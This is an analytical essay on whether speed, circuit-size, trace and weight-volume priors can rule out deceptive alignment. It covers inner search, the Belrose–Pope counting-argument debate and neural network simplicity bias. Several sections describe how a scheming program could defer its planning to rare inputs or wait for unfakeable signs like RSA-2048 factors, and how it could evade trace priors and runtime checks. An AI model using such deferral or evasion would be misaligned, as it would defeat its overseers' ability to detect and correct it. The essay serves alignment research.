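Suppose two programs solve a task. Program A is 20 bits long and takes 10^6 steps per run, while program B is 40 bits long and takes 10^3 steps. Universal search, which runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time, takes about 2^length × runtime steps to find a program. It needs about 10^12 steps to find A and about 10^15 to find B.

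| Number of uses | Total steps with A | Total steps with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 × 10^12 | 1.10 × 10^15 |
| 1 million | 2.05 × 10^12 | 1.10 × 10^15 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 × 10^15 | 1.10 × 10^15 |
| 10 billion | 1.00 × 10^16 | 1.11 × 10^15 |

B is a thousand times faster than A, but it takes about 1.1 billion uses to make up for the steps spent finding it. A learner that minimised its total number of steps would use A unless it expected to run the program more often than that.

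In general, finding a program of length l and runtime t and then using it n times takes about

t × (2^l + n) steps

As long as n is much smaller than 2^l, this total is about 2^l × t, and minimising it means minimising l + log2 t, the quantity in Levin complexity. Length stops mattering only when n is much larger than 2^l. Making the outer penalty on computation a thousand times heavier would not change the comparison between A and B, since it would multiply both totals by the same factor. The inner search in effect penalises programs mainly for their length, even if the developers penalised only computation.

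Under such a search, the strategic program's 20-bit advantage matters far more than its 1% slowdown. If finding the strategic program took only as long as running it once, about 10^9 steps, which is unrealistically fast, finding the direct program would take about 10^15 steps. The direct program saves 10^7 steps per use, so it would take about a hundred million uses to make up for the longer search. Counting gates made the odds against the strategic circuit astronomical because the reasoning was built into it, but here only the search is built in.

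### How the search sets its own exchange rate

Universal search could never find programs ten thousand bits long, so a practical inner search would have to be much more efficient. The more efficiently it finds long programs, the less it penalises length. If a local search, which improves a program a piece at a time, needed only 2^(l/2) × t steps to find a program of length l and runtime t, doubling the runtime would count as much as adding two bits of length, instead of one as in universal search.

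The direct program would come first only if 20 extra bits lengthened the search by less than 1%. That increase is far smaller than in universal search, but it is not absurd. If search time grew only in proportion to a program's length, the extra 20 bits would add 0.2%, while faster candidates would save 1%. Hubinger's conclusion therefore depends on search time rising steeply with length. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he argues that the fastest search is heavily biased towards the algorithms it can reach most easily, which are probably simple ones. He doesn't estimate how strong this bias is.

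An inner search can also penalise runtime more than the outer prior does. Because S_Fast counts length twice, it favours a short universal search over storing a long program, as long as a short test can recognise the right program. That search then weighs running time against length as S_Kt does, giving running time more relative weight than S_Fast does.

### Would the smallest circuit search at all?

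Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned Hubinger's first assumption. Engineers use machine learning because they can't write down a program that recognises images, but running such a program would be faster than learning one afresh each time. The smallest circuit should therefore contain the result of the search rather than the search itself. If it has to handle several tasks, it can identify the current one and run the best policy for it. Shah regarded this as the same reasoning that suggests a smallest circuit contains no deception.

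Hubinger answers that stored results take up more space with every task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. Suppose a 180-bit description identifies each task and a 20-bit program solves it. A circuit that stores the programs needs about 200 gates per task. A circuit that searches for a program like A needs about 10^12 gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both need the same extra gates to run the program, so the searching circuit is smaller once there are more than about five billion tasks.

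This is a large number, but it is small compared with the number of tasks like "classify this image according to these examples", where changing one example gives a new task. There are 2^10,000 possible combinations of ten 1,000-bit examples. Most are meaningless, but far more than five billion are meaningful.

This reply works for circuits because a circuit's size includes the whole table of stored results. A penalty on running time alone would favour the table no matter how many tasks there were.

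Shah also had in mind heuristics that solve many related tasks directly, which fall between a table and a search. Hubinger gave the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. He would be surprised if anything were much faster than gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill from a starting point. Shah agreed that no table could cover infinitely many functions, but still expected good heuristics to beat general optimisation wherever the inputs have a reasonable amount of structure.

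Both could be right about different functions. The minimum of a parabola ax² + bx + c is at -b/(2a), so a circuit can calculate it with a few operations and no search. No comparable formula exists for convex functions in general. Neither of them offered evidence on which kind of task a capable AI system mostly faces.

Hubinger thought tasks involving learning would arise naturally in diverse environments. He cited a 2019 paper by Ortega and colleagues, who wrote that learning algorithms can emerge in a system of limited capacity even if its developers did not set out to train one. A commenter objected that the paper's proof is about when data from one source are equivalent to data from several, and does not mention a trained model that searches. Hubinger accepted that reading of the proof but thought the paper's wider point supported him, because a learning algorithm is a kind of search.

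### Does training select for inner search?

Even if some smallest circuits perform search, ordinary training may not produce systems that do. The 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that the usual case for inner search confuses a program's length with the resources that training limits. A human programmer often wants the shortest program that works, and with unlimited computation that is usually some kind of search. Gradient descent instead adjusts the parameters of a network whose computation is fixed in advance.

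The post describes a budget of at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. That makes 5 billion operations in total. If each operation counts as one step of the search, finding program A by universal search would take about 200 times the whole budget. Computation the network spends on comparing candidates can't go towards a better direct policy, so the post predicts something closer to a bundle of heuristics.

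When asked how this fits with Hubinger's result, the post's author called the two mostly independent. Hubinger asks whether a penalty on computation can rule out deception completely, so a single bad case is enough to show that it can't. The post is about what training usually produces, and its author argues that search is not the most efficient method for modern tasks and networks. The author also thought one could probably repeat Hubinger's reduction for the size of a network's weights, which gradient descent tends to keep small, so the result would again depend on the premise.

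The post allows exceptions. In a maze that changes every time, there may be no shortcut that makes search unnecessary, and a preference for simplicity could then favour search. Future training methods might also encode networks in short descriptions, as evolution encodes instructions for a brain in a genome. The budget also covers only a single pass through a network. A language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning runs many passes before it answers, so it can do more computation to compare candidates.

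In the comments, Wentworth disputed the post's use of "search" to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. The post contrasts AlphaZero, a game-playing program that can examine tens of thousands of positions before a move, with AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft and very probably does nothing like that. Wentworth counts as search any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, and says skilled searchers spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies.

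Wentworth's broad sense makes Hubinger's first assumption easier to accept, since any capable system would have to solve problems in general. But it weakens the case for the second, a bias towards short programs. A search through many candidates is likely to have that bias because it reaches short programs first, whereas a method that works out its solution almost directly need not.

### Simplicity priors have the same problem

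In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argues that a prior based only on program length has the same problem, because the simplest search algorithm may use a different measure of simplicity from the one that selected it. He thinks this is the best reply on behalf of speed priors.

A simplicity prior that ignores runtime can select a search that takes runtime into account. Universal search is an example. It is a very short program, so a simplicity prior gives it a lot of weight. It runs candidate programs side by side and returns the one with the lowest total of length and log runtime. A search that tried programs strictly in order of length could get stuck on one that runs forever, and to avoid such programs it would need a long list of them, which universal search does not need.

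Switching from the Solomonoff prior to Levin's exchange rate adds a penalty of only 0.014 bits for the strategic program's extra reasoning, whereas switching from circuit size to Levin's rate removes a penalty of more than 300 million bits. Developers who relied on a heavy penalty for computation would therefore lose nearly all their protection if the learned program did its own search.

### Attempts to pass the penalty on

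Hubinger called the missing property "forwarding the guarantee". If a measure led the smallest circuit to search only for other smallest circuits, his counterexample might fail. He left open which measures would do this, and in 2022 two researchers he mentored tried to find one.

One researcher began by looking for a fixed point, a prior whose highest-scoring search uses the same prior internally. The researcher modelled inner search as a procedure that, in each round, adds *a* new programs to a list and runs every program on the list for *b* steps. A program at position *k* with runtime *t* finishes after about *k*/*a* + *t*/*b* rounds, so the ratio of *a* to *b* sets the balance between program length and runtime.

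The search must specify that ratio, and the number of bits this takes varies erratically. A ratio of 1 to 1 takes almost none, while 99 to 100 takes about 13, although the two searches behave almost identically. The search's running time also depends on where solutions lie in the list. The researcher could not say in general whether a fixed point exists. A slight change in the outer prior can switch which search scores best, which makes the usual fixed-point theorems hard to apply. In any case, a prior that heavily penalised time would probably favour a much better-informed search than this one.

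Next, the researcher considered circuits in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate, forming a tree. Different tasks then could not share intermediate results. The smallest tree for a combined task would have to contain the smallest tree for each part, so the guarantee would automatically extend to each part.

These trees are impractically large because they must recalculate a result every time they use it. The parity of eight bits takes 21 gates in an ordinary circuit and 63 in a tree. For a million bits, it takes about three million gates in a circuit and 10^12 in a tree. The researcher also worried that trees would generalise badly, since every additional hypothesis a tree evaluates makes it larger.

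The proof was only a sketch, and small cases contradict it. Suppose an extra input t tells the circuit whether to compute x AND y (t = 0) or x OR y (t = 1). Computing both and selecting one takes five gates. The tree (x AND (y OR t)) OR (t AND y) does the same job with four gates, and no part of it computes x AND y or x OR y on its own. Parts of a tree can serve several tasks if the tasks use the same input wires, so even this restriction does not guarantee that the penalty passes down.

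A different approach was to make the final program a larger part of the total cost. If a search generates n candidates, taking m steps to generate each one, f steps to run it and l steps to score it, and then runs the winner for f* steps, the total is

n × (m + f + l) + f*

If a search runs a million candidates for a million steps each, the winner's final run is about a millionth of the total, so a penalty on total steps barely affects that run. The researcher proposed giving the learner a tool that runs and scores candidates, with a smaller penalty on the steps the tool uses. Some penalty had to remain, because otherwise any search inside a candidate would go unpenalised.

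Suppose the discount is a factor of a million, scoring takes no time, and generating a candidate takes 100 steps. Running the candidates now counts as a million steps, the same as the final run, but generating them counts as 100 million. The final run is still only about 1% of the total. Most of the penalty falls on generating candidates, which favours programs that are quick to generate, probably short ones. The learner might also disguise other hard computations as candidates to get the discount. On realistic tasks, developers would not know how to divide the work into subtasks, so they would not know which training examples the tool should use for scoring.

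The researcher's last proposal was to make the search explicit by having the learner either answer directly or hand over a program to run in its place. The penalty would apply only to the program that finally answered. But if the learner saw the question first, it could work out the answer with unlimited computation and hand over a program that just printed it. If it saw nothing, it would have no basis for choosing a program. Even a heavy penalty on the last program would be useless if earlier levels of the search had already excluded all the fast programs.

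The other researcher tried to measure the final program's running time without looking inside the learner. Developers would train copies of the learner to stop progressively earlier and give a different answer, until one returned the last candidate the original had rejected. The difference in running time between that copy and the original would be the final program's own running time, which developers could then penalise.

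Finding this point by repeated halving takes a number of extra training runs equal to about log2 of the final program's runtime. For a program of 10^9 steps, that is about 31 training runs for every evaluation of the loss, the score that training is meant to reduce. The method also fails if the learner runs several candidates side by side, or if its search changes when its time limit does. A deceptive program could defeat it deliberately by making the last part of its work look like a separate program, so that only that part was penalised. The researcher suggested choosing the stopping times at random to expose such decoys, but did not want safety to depend on a contest with a deceptive program.

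## Which inputs the runtime is counted on

In the running example, a program takes the same number of steps on every input, but few real programs do. A speed penalty uses a single runtime for each program, so its designer must choose which inputs to count. This choice matters most for a strategic program that reasons about strategy on only a few inputs.

Let T(x) be the number of steps a program takes on input x. There are infinitely many possible inputs, so the definitions below cover only inputs of n bits. In the last definition, μ(x) is the share of training inputs equal to x.

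| Count | Formula |
|---|---|
| Worst case | largest T(x) over all x |
| Uniform average | sum of T(x) / 2^n over all x |
| Training average | sum of μ(x) × T(x) over all x |

Suppose a program looks for a name on an unsorted list of 1,000 names by reading from the top. It takes 1,000 steps in the worst case and about 500 on average if every name is equally likely. If 99% of the requests in training are for the first name and the rest are for the last, it averages about 11 steps in training.

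### Planning that rarely runs

In this invented example, a task takes 10^9 steps on every input. The direct program only does the task. The strategic program also spends 10^4 steps on each input checking for signs that training is over. On one training input in a million, the check finds a possible sign, and the program spends another 10^9 steps on full planning. In training, the planning always classifies this as a false alarm, so the program does the task and its outputs match the direct program's.

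The average number of extra steps in training is 10^4 + 10^9/10^6 = 11,000, about 0.001% of the task. In the worst case, the running time doubles. The uniform average depends on how the check handles strings that never occur in training, most of which are meaningless. The table assumes that the check flags half of them as suspicious. It also assumes one gate per step for the circuit. The circuit must contain the planning gates whether or not it uses their output.

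| Count | Direct program | Strategic program | Extra penalty at one bit per doubling | Extra penalty at one bit per step or gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training average | 10^9 | 1.000011 × 10^9 | 0.000016 bits | 11,000 bits |
| Uniform average | 10^9 | 1.50001 × 10^9 | 0.58 bits | 500 million bits |
| Worst case | 10^9 | 2.00001 × 10^9 | 1 bit | 1 billion bits |
| Circuit size | 10^9 gates | 2.00001 × 10^9 gates | 1 bit | 1 billion bits |

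A prior based on the length of a circuit's description, at roughly 30 bits per gate, would raise the last figure to about 32 billion bits.

The worst-case count and circuit size both include the planning in full. The check accounts for 10,000 of the 11,000 steps added to the training average. Without the check, the planning would add only 0.0001% to the average.

Under a logarithmic penalty, none of these counts offsets a 20-bit saving in length. To offset it, the penalty on the training average would have to be about 1.26 million bits per doubling of runtime, compared with about 1,400 when the strategic reasoning took 1% more time on every input. In the earlier example, a lookup table overtook the direct program at about 10 million bits per doubling, so deferring the planning removes much of the range of penalties in which the direct program is preferred.

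A linear penalty still favours the direct program under every count, but deferral cuts the penalty on the training average from 10 million bits to 11,000. The deferring program would have to average fewer than 20 extra steps per input to bring that penalty below 20 bits.

If no training input triggers the check, the planning adds nothing to the average runtime over the training inputs, even if it would take 10^30 steps. The worst-case runtime would rise to 10^30 steps, and the resulting logarithmic penalty of about 70 bits would exceed the 20 bits saved.

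But the worst-case count misses planning on easy inputs. Suppose the task takes 3 × 10^9 steps on its hardest input and 10^9 on all the others. The strategic program could do its full planning on every easy input without raising its maximum runtime, although its average runtime in training would nearly double. Circuit size would still include the planning, unless the circuit could do it with gates that the task leaves idle on easy inputs.

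Developers cannot measure a program's worst-case runtime by testing, since there are about 10^54 inputs of 180 bits. They can cap the runtime by stopping the program after a set number of steps, but the cap has to stay in place after deployment. A cap that applies only in training does not affect a program whose long computation is triggered by a check that never goes off there.

### Why circuits count the worst case

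*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes that the size of an unrolled circuit depends on a limit on the program's running time. That limit has to cover the slowest input, so the circuit contains gates that go unused on most inputs.

In cryptography, such unused gates have increased the amount of data that must be sent. In a garbled circuit, two parties compute a result from their private data by having one send the other an encrypted circuit. According to *Stacked Garbling* (Heath and Kolesnikov, 2020), cryptographers widely believed that the sender had to transmit the whole circuit, including branches whose results the computation later discards. The paper's method removes the extra communication for inactive branches, so the amount of data sent depends on the length of the longest path through the program, which is closer to the worst-case running time than to the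 total number of gates.

Circuit depth is also a worst-case measure, but it has an average-case version. *Improving the Average Delay of Sorting* (Jakoby, Liśkiewicz and colleagues, 2007) defines a gate's delay on a given input as the time when the values that have reached the gate determine its output. For example, an OR gate can output 1 as soon as either of its inputs is 1. The circuit's average delay is the time until its last output is determined, averaged over a distribution of inputs.

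Jakoby and colleagues report that many functions have circuits that are exponentially faster on average than the best worst-case circuit. For example, a chain of OR gates can test whether any of 1,024 bits is 1. If the last gate reads the first bit directly, it can output 1 after one step whenever that bit is 1. Otherwise it needs the result from the gate before it, which reads the second bit, and so on. With random bits, the average delay is about two steps, although the chain is 1,023 gates deep and the shallowest circuit of two-input gates has depth 10. Parity has no such speedup, because the answer always depends on every bit.

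Deferred planning barely raises the average delay, just as it barely raises the training average. Suppose the task takes a million levels of gates, and the planning takes another million and can start only when the task is finished. The depth doubles. But on nearly all training inputs the check finds nothing suspicious, so the final switch can pass on the task's answer without waiting for the planning. The switch adds two levels, and the planning adds a million levels on one input in a million, which is one level on average. The average delay therefore rises from 1,000,000 to about 1,000,003.

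### What the check costs

A defender of the training average can reply that the strategic program still has to run its check on every input. How long the check takes depends on how hard it is to recognise a real opportunity. Carlsmith compares a schemer to someone thinking of staging a coup in a surveillance state where the police control much of what he sees and keep trying to trick him into acting. If telling traps from real opportunities took 10^7 steps per input, the strategic program would again be 1% slower.

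A schemer could use a faster check by waiting for an unmistakable sign, such as the factors of RSA-2048 appearing in its input. A computer that handles 64 bits at a time can verify them with about 256 multiplications, well within 10^4 steps. Carlsmith objects that no such obvious opportunity may arise before the system has helped humans to close off its chances of escape. Missing those chances would harm the schemer's plans, but only after training, so no speed prior counts it.

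Deferral may also remove the strategic program's length advantage. In the running example, it was 20 bits shorter than the direct program because it worked out on every input what its trainers wanted. If it skips that reasoning on 999,999 inputs in a million, it must get the answer from somewhere else. Writing the answer into its code would use up the 20 bits, and the check would add more. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* describes a fast deceptive program of this kind, which is both longer and slower than the honest one.

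Hubinger's counter-reply is that a program whose memory lasts from one input to the next can work out the objective once, without having it written into its code, and so keep its 20-bit advantage.

Storing the conclusion does not remove the need for the check, because whether there is a real opportunity depends on the current input. Memory could shorten the check, for example by keeping a list of signs to look for. If the check took 100 steps, the average overhead in the deferral example would be 1,100 steps, most of it from the rare planning, and the logarithmic penalty would be under two millionths of a bit.

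So the reply holds best for a program that has no lasting memory and whose developers set good traps. Otherwise the training average gives little protection against deferred planning, and program length matters far more.

### Honest code that training never needs

Runtime penalties can also remove computation that would have helped after training. In Hubinger's bouncing spheres example, the shortcut of checking only neighbours is faster on every input, so a penalty based on any of the three counts favours it as long as the training data contains no mixing.

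A programmer might add a fallback that checks all the pairs whenever a sphere leaves its neighbourhood. Like deferred strategic planning, this runs a quick test on every input and a long computation on a few, but its purpose is honest. If the spheres never mix in training, the fallback adds only the test's runtime to the training average, but it adds its full computation to the worst-case runtime and the circuit size. The counts that penalise rare strategic planning most heavily therefore also penalise rare honest work most heavily. Every count favours the bare shortcut, which is shorter and faster than the version with the fallback, though the training average favours it by less.

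The sorting circuits that Jakoby and colleagues designed also do extra work only in rare cases. A circuit compares the first bits of two long numbers and waits for a comparison of the rest only if those bits match. Among 1,024 random numbers, the chance that any two share their first 30 bits is at most about one in a thousand. If training never included such a pair, a speed penalty would favour a circuit that compared only the first 30 bits and sometimes got the order wrong.

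Loops raise a similar problem. Suppose a program adds up a list of numbers, and every list in training contains ten. A loop takes about four steps per number: one to add it, one to move along the list, one to test for the end and one to jump back. A program with ten additions written out in a row takes ten steps instead of about 40, but it ignores everything after the tenth number on a longer list.

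If the ten additions take 150 bits more code than the loop (another invented figure), S_Kt favours the loop, because running four times faster reduces the penalty by only two bits. A speed prior favours the unrolled version once its penalty exceeds 75 bits per doubling of the running time. For programs that spend most of their time in such loops, this is far below the 1,400 bits per doubling needed to outweigh a 20-bit saving when strategic reasoning takes 1% of the time. Hubinger gives loop unrolling and memorised answers as the two main ways a speed prior damages generalisation.

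Memorisation does not always harm generalisation. Suppose 1,000 common questions make up half the training inputs, and storing each one with its answer takes 200 bits. A program that looks these up and works out the rest would need 200,000 bits of extra code, but it would roughly halve its average runtime on the training inputs and could still answer new questions. Its worst-case runtime would not improve, because uncommon questions would take as long as before. Generalisation suffers when the table covers all the training inputs and the penalty makes it worth deleting the general method.

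### Penalising unused parts directly

*Training Trace Priors* proposes penalising a circuit for gates that almost always give the same output on the training inputs, rather than for how long it runs. The reasoning is that a schemer needs some mechanism to decide when to defect, and in the simplest case this is a gate that outputs 0 throughout training.

The first version favours gates that output 0 and 1 equally often. This penalises honest circuits with separate parts for common and rare cases, such as an image classifier that sees many cats and few dogs. A more lenient version penalises a gate only if it output one of the two values fewer than some fixed number of times, say 100. This version would not penalise the dog detector once training included enough dogs.

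In the deferral example, the gate that starts the planning would fire about ten times in ten million training inputs, so the more forgiving version would penalise it. After several hundred million inputs, that gate would almost certainly have fired more than 100 times, and the penalty would no longer apply. The gate that makes the program defect never fires in training, so it would be penalised however long training lasted.

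A circuit could evade the penalty by varying which gates perform its check. A commenter suggested pairing a network with its mirror image and choosing at random which half to use, so that every part is active half the time. The post's reply was that this doubles the circuit's size, which a size penalty would discourage. The more serious worry was a circuit that runs an internal program line by line. If the number of rounds in a loop varies with the input, different gates would perform the check on different inputs, and evading the penalty might take only a few extra gates. The post therefore estimates that such priors provide only a few bits of protection.

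Bad behaviour may also not require any parts of the model that go unused in training. Another commenter noted that a model trained to add single digits might use exactly the same algorithm for 10 + 2, and that deceptive behaviour could likewise come from algorithms the model already uses, applied to a new input.

*Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* compares the trace prior with a penalty on circuit depth. Both would turn a physics simulator into one that only computes the interactions that came up in training. The trace prior would also replace constant calculations with stored values, whereas the depth penalty does not affect those off the longest path. But the trace prior does not penalise depth, so it does not favour tables of results that take a lot of computation to produce.

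### More varied training data

The obvious remedy for bad shortcuts is to include examples where they fail. Hubinger also suggests this, and adds that a speed penalty should be compared with other priors that developers could implement, since nobody can implement a Kolmogorov-style prior competitively. By that standard, a moderate speed penalty might make models only slightly less competitive.

The amount of variety needed depends on the size of the penalty. A program can keep a shortcut and store the exceptions, so a few counterexamples may not remove it. At 1,400 bits per doubling of running time, the neighbour check in the spheres example saves about 5,660 bits. If each exception takes 200 bits to store, 29 examples of mixing would be needed to give the general program a lower total in bits. At 1.26 million bits per doubling, the level needed to offset the 20-bit saving in the deferral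 example, about 25,000 examples would be needed.

Varied data also increases the average runtime of a strategic program that defers its planning. If developers plant enough convincing false opportunities to trigger full planning on one training input in a hundred instead of one in a million, the program's average runtime in training rises by 1%. The linear penalty goes back up to about 10 million bits, but the logarithmic penalty is still only about 0.014 bits.

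This works only for signs that developers can fake. They can't put the factors of RSA-2048 in a training input, because nobody knows them, so a program that waits for those factors would never have to plan during training.

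## Do these measures apply to a neural network of fixed size?

Designers choose a neural network's size before training, and training then adjusts the weights. One run of the network on an input, called a forward pass, takes the same number of multiplications and additions whatever the weights are. Every candidate therefore has the same size and speed, so a prior that compares programs by length or running time seems to rank them all equally.

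This objection comes from a debate that began with a different argument, that training will probably produce schemers because far more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. Belrose and Pope (2024) answered that argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples could give any answers to the other 99,999,008 problems, so almost every function that fits the examples fails on new ones. The same counting argument implies that the network should memorise its examples, but networks trained on this task generalise.

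Hubinger replied that the parody makes a subtle but basic mathematical mistake. It counts functions, while a simplicity prior gives weight to programs, and a short program for addition has a huge number of equivalents that differ only in parts that do nothing. One of the essay's two authors answered that deep learning searches over the weights of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, never over Turing machines or circuits of varying length, so the Solomonoff prior, speed priors and circuit priors do not apply. Belrose also wrote that she does not mean the Solomonoff prior when she talks about simplicity.

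Hubinger said he had used Kolmogorov complexity only because it is a simple framework to reason about. He thought it was trivial to restrict the mathematics to algorithms of a fixed size, and said he usually does so. His critic did not see how to do this and asked for an example.

### Length survives a fixed size, but running time becomes a deadline

A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gave something close to an example by treating a network as a Python file of exactly one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A lookup table of the training data might fill half the file. The other 4 million bits can be anything, such as comments that the computer ignores, so 2^4,000,000 files contain this table. If a general method needs only 1,000 bytes, it leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 files contain it. A learner that picked at random among the files that fit the data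 would almost certainly pick the general method, even though all the files are the same length.

A fraction 2^(-l) of the files begin with a given l-bit program, and this fraction is the program's weight under a length prior. Among files of 20,000 bits, 2^10,000 begin with the strategic program and 2^9,980 with the direct one, so the odds are 2^20 to 1 in favour of the strategic program, as before.

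We can also equalise running times by making fast programs wait until a common deadline. This gives K^t, the measure with a fixed time limit, under which the strategic program keeps its full 20-bit advantage if it meets the deadline.

A penalty on circuit size carries over better to a network of fixed size. If every circuit has two billion gates, one that needs fewer of them leaves more gates free to compute anything. The direct circuit needs ten million fewer gates than the strategic one, so it still has an advantage of hundreds of millions of bits.

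Hubinger is therefore right that a fixed size does not rule out such priors. But in these examples, spare bits and gates have no effect on the output. Spare weights in a neural network can change the output, so fewer of their settings are acceptable, and the odds may differ from those for files.

Another commenter argued that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simplicity. A larger network has room for algorithms that take more computation, so speed matters less and the simplest fitting algorithm is more likely to be available. If schemers are simpler than honest systems, scheming would become more likely as networks grow. The commenter's evidence was that larger networks generalise better, which supports the conclusion only if simplicity is the reason they do. Widening a network also adds no layers, so it doesn't make room for an algorithm that needs more steps in sequence.

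Hubinger had once thought a circuit prior might rule out deceptive alignment, but by 2024 he no longer did, and he did not offer one as a safeguard. In his counterexample, the smallest circuit runs a search that can return a deceptive policy. His critic thought he was very likely wrong about that. Both agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer. Hubinger said he would be happy to count settings of a real network's weights instead, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it. He expected more from experiments than from theory.

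### What still varies inside the network

Two networks of the same size can use their capacity differently, and each formal measure has a rough counterpart in that difference.

| Measure | Counterpart in one forward pass | What strategic reasoning costs |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | the fixed duration of the pass | nothing, if it fits |
| Circuit size | the weights and layers that a computation occupies | capacity that other work could have used |
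| Circuit depth | the number of layers that a computation needs in sequence | layers, if the task has to wait for it |
| Description length | the share of weight settings that produce the behaviour | a smaller share, if it needs weights of its own |

Strategic reasoning incurs no training penalty while the network has spare capacity. If the task needs 90% of a network and strategic reasoning needs 1%, the network can do both, and its outputs are as good as those of a network that does the task directly. If the task could use every weight, the strategic network would do it slightly worse and have a slightly higher loss on each training example. A circuit-size prior, by contrast, penalises every gate whether or not there is room for it. Carlsmith's comparison of shares of a budget therefore works best for a network that is nearly full.

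A network's depth strictly limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Suppose a network has 100 layers, the task needs 95 of them in sequence, and strategic reasoning needs ten. If the network must finish the reasoning before it can start the task, it needs 105 layers, more than it has. If it can do the reasoning in parallel with the task, 100 layers are enough. As with a depth penalty on circuits, parallel reasoning adds almost no depth. If the task needs only 60 layers, the reasoning fits either way.

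Belrose and Pope argue that a network's usable depth is smaller than its number of layers suggests, because modern deep networks are ensembles of shallower ones. They say that scheming seems to need chains of if-then reasoning, which shallow networks would implement badly. The same limitation would apply to other planning, though. A network that can carry out long chains of reasoning for its task has the depth to do so for other purposes, unless the task already uses all of that depth.

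### Weight volume as a stand-in for description length

The probability that a network with randomly chosen weights computes a particular function is that function's volume, the share of weight settings that produce it. Functions with more volume are more likely to come up by chance, just as general methods were more likely to come up among the one-megabyte files.

In 2019, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued that this probability falls exponentially as functions become more complex. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the idea on functions that take seven bits and return one. Such a function has a table of 128 outputs, so there are 2^128 of them, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights of a ten-layer network and recorded which functions came up. The relation they discuss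 is

P(f) ≲ 2^(-a × K(f) + b)

where a and b are constants and K(f) is an estimate of the complexity of f's output table.

The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the network with the strongest bias, the probability of each function fell at about the same rate, so the network was about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. A uniform choice among all functions would almost always give a complex one.

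Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. In tanh networks, they weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but the trained networks generalised much worse on simple targets. They argue that this happens because volume acts as the prior, so it alone determines the relative probabilities of the functions that fit the training data. They also cite an earlier comparison in which ordinary training and random sampling led to roughly the same functions on many data sets.

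*Nature Communications* published the work in 2025. It is good evidence that volume favours simple functions in small networks, but weaker evidence for the length prior in the running example, for four reasons.

The formula gives an upper limit on a function's volume. This limit is low for complex functions, but simple functions can also have little volume. A function with a short program that runs for a very long time may have no volume at all, because no setting of a small network's weights can compute it.

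The researchers also had to estimate complexity, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. They used a method from file compression based on finding repeated patterns. A string such as the binary digits of pi has a short program but no obvious repetition, so the method would give it a high complexity. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether volume follows Kolmogorov complexity or a version of it that counts only fast programs.

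The preference for shorter programs also depends on the constant a. If a strategic and a direct program differ in length by 20 bits, volume favours the shorter one by up to a million to one when a is 1, but by only 4 to 1 when a is 0.1.

Finally, these experiments measure the volume of a function, which is a table of outputs, however the network computes it. A schemer that never got a chance to defect would have the same table as an honest system, and therefore the same volume. If it does defect on some input, its table differs there. In a table of 128 entries, one reversed answer takes up to seven extra bits to specify, whether it results from a plan or a random fault.

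Belrose and Pope make a related argument that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. This bias would count against defection even if the defection took little reasoning.

### Does each extra computation shrink the volume?

To compare the direct and strategic programs, we need the volume of weight settings that produce each mechanism. In reply to Carlsmith's report, Pope argues that counting a mechanism's variants is a poor guide to this volume. Pope's example is an image generator that first draws a llama internally, deletes it and then draws the picture the user asked for. There are many possible llamas, so simple counting would make this the usual method. But a network that draws a llama must set some of its weights to do so, while a network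 that doesn't can leave those weights almost anywhere, so networks without the llama are far more common.

Pope thinks the same is true of having a goal and working out from it that one should do well in training. The circuits for these steps constrain the weights, which reduces the volume more than the variety of possible goals increases it. Suppose strategic reasoning needs a million weights, and a random value for each is good enough half the time. The reasoning then reduces the volume by a factor of 2^1,000,000. If 1,024 different goals would work, that increases the volume by a factor of only 2^10.

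This amounts to a size penalty, and like the removal argument for circuits, it is weak if the reasoning runs on planning circuits that the task needs anyway. In that case, a schemer needs extra weights only to hold its goal and connect it to the planner, while an honest network needs weights to represent what its trainers want. Pope considers the reply that a schemer's goal might be a compact way to store the motive to do well, and answers that the circuits for working out what to do also count as complexity. His answer is strong only if those circuits serve no other purpose.

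Pope also argues that short parallel computations occupy more volume than long serial ones. Suppose a network has 12 layers, each step of a computation takes one layer, and information can pass unchanged through the layers in between. The layers for a chain of eight steps can be chosen in 495 ways. The layers for a chain of four steps can also be chosen in 495 ways, so two independent four-step chains can be placed in 495 × 495 = 245,025 ways. Both arrangements constrain the same number of weights, but the parallel one has 495 times the volume, an advantage of about nine bits.

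For scheming, this advantage favours reasoning that runs in parallel with the task over reasoning that comes before it, but it does little to help schemers against direct networks. If each of the four extra steps constrains 1,000 weights at one bit each, the reasoning loses 4,000 bits of volume, and the extra placements recover only a few.

### Networks that repeat their layers

Volume and description length diverge when a network repeats a computation. A network with seven separate layers, like a circuit without loops, needs suitable weights in all seven, and each layer reduces the volume, even if the network could be described briefly as "copy the first layer six times".

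Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, found that some trained networks come close to such copying. They studied vision transformers, which pass an image through a stack of similar layers called blocks. For a 12-layer model called DINOv2, they trained a substitute that applies one block seven times and then a second block five times. They trained the substitute to reproduce the activations of every layer, not just the final output.

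With two blocks, the substitute classified ImageNet images with 81.2% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the original. With three blocks it reached 83.0%. Swapping the original's layers within a group preserved accuracy, but swapping them between groups ruined it.

From this, Jacobs and colleagues derive a limit on Levin complexity. If k blocks reproduce a network of L layers exactly and take no longer to run, then

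Kt(network) ≤ bits to describe the k blocks + log(running time) + a term that grows as k × log L + a constant

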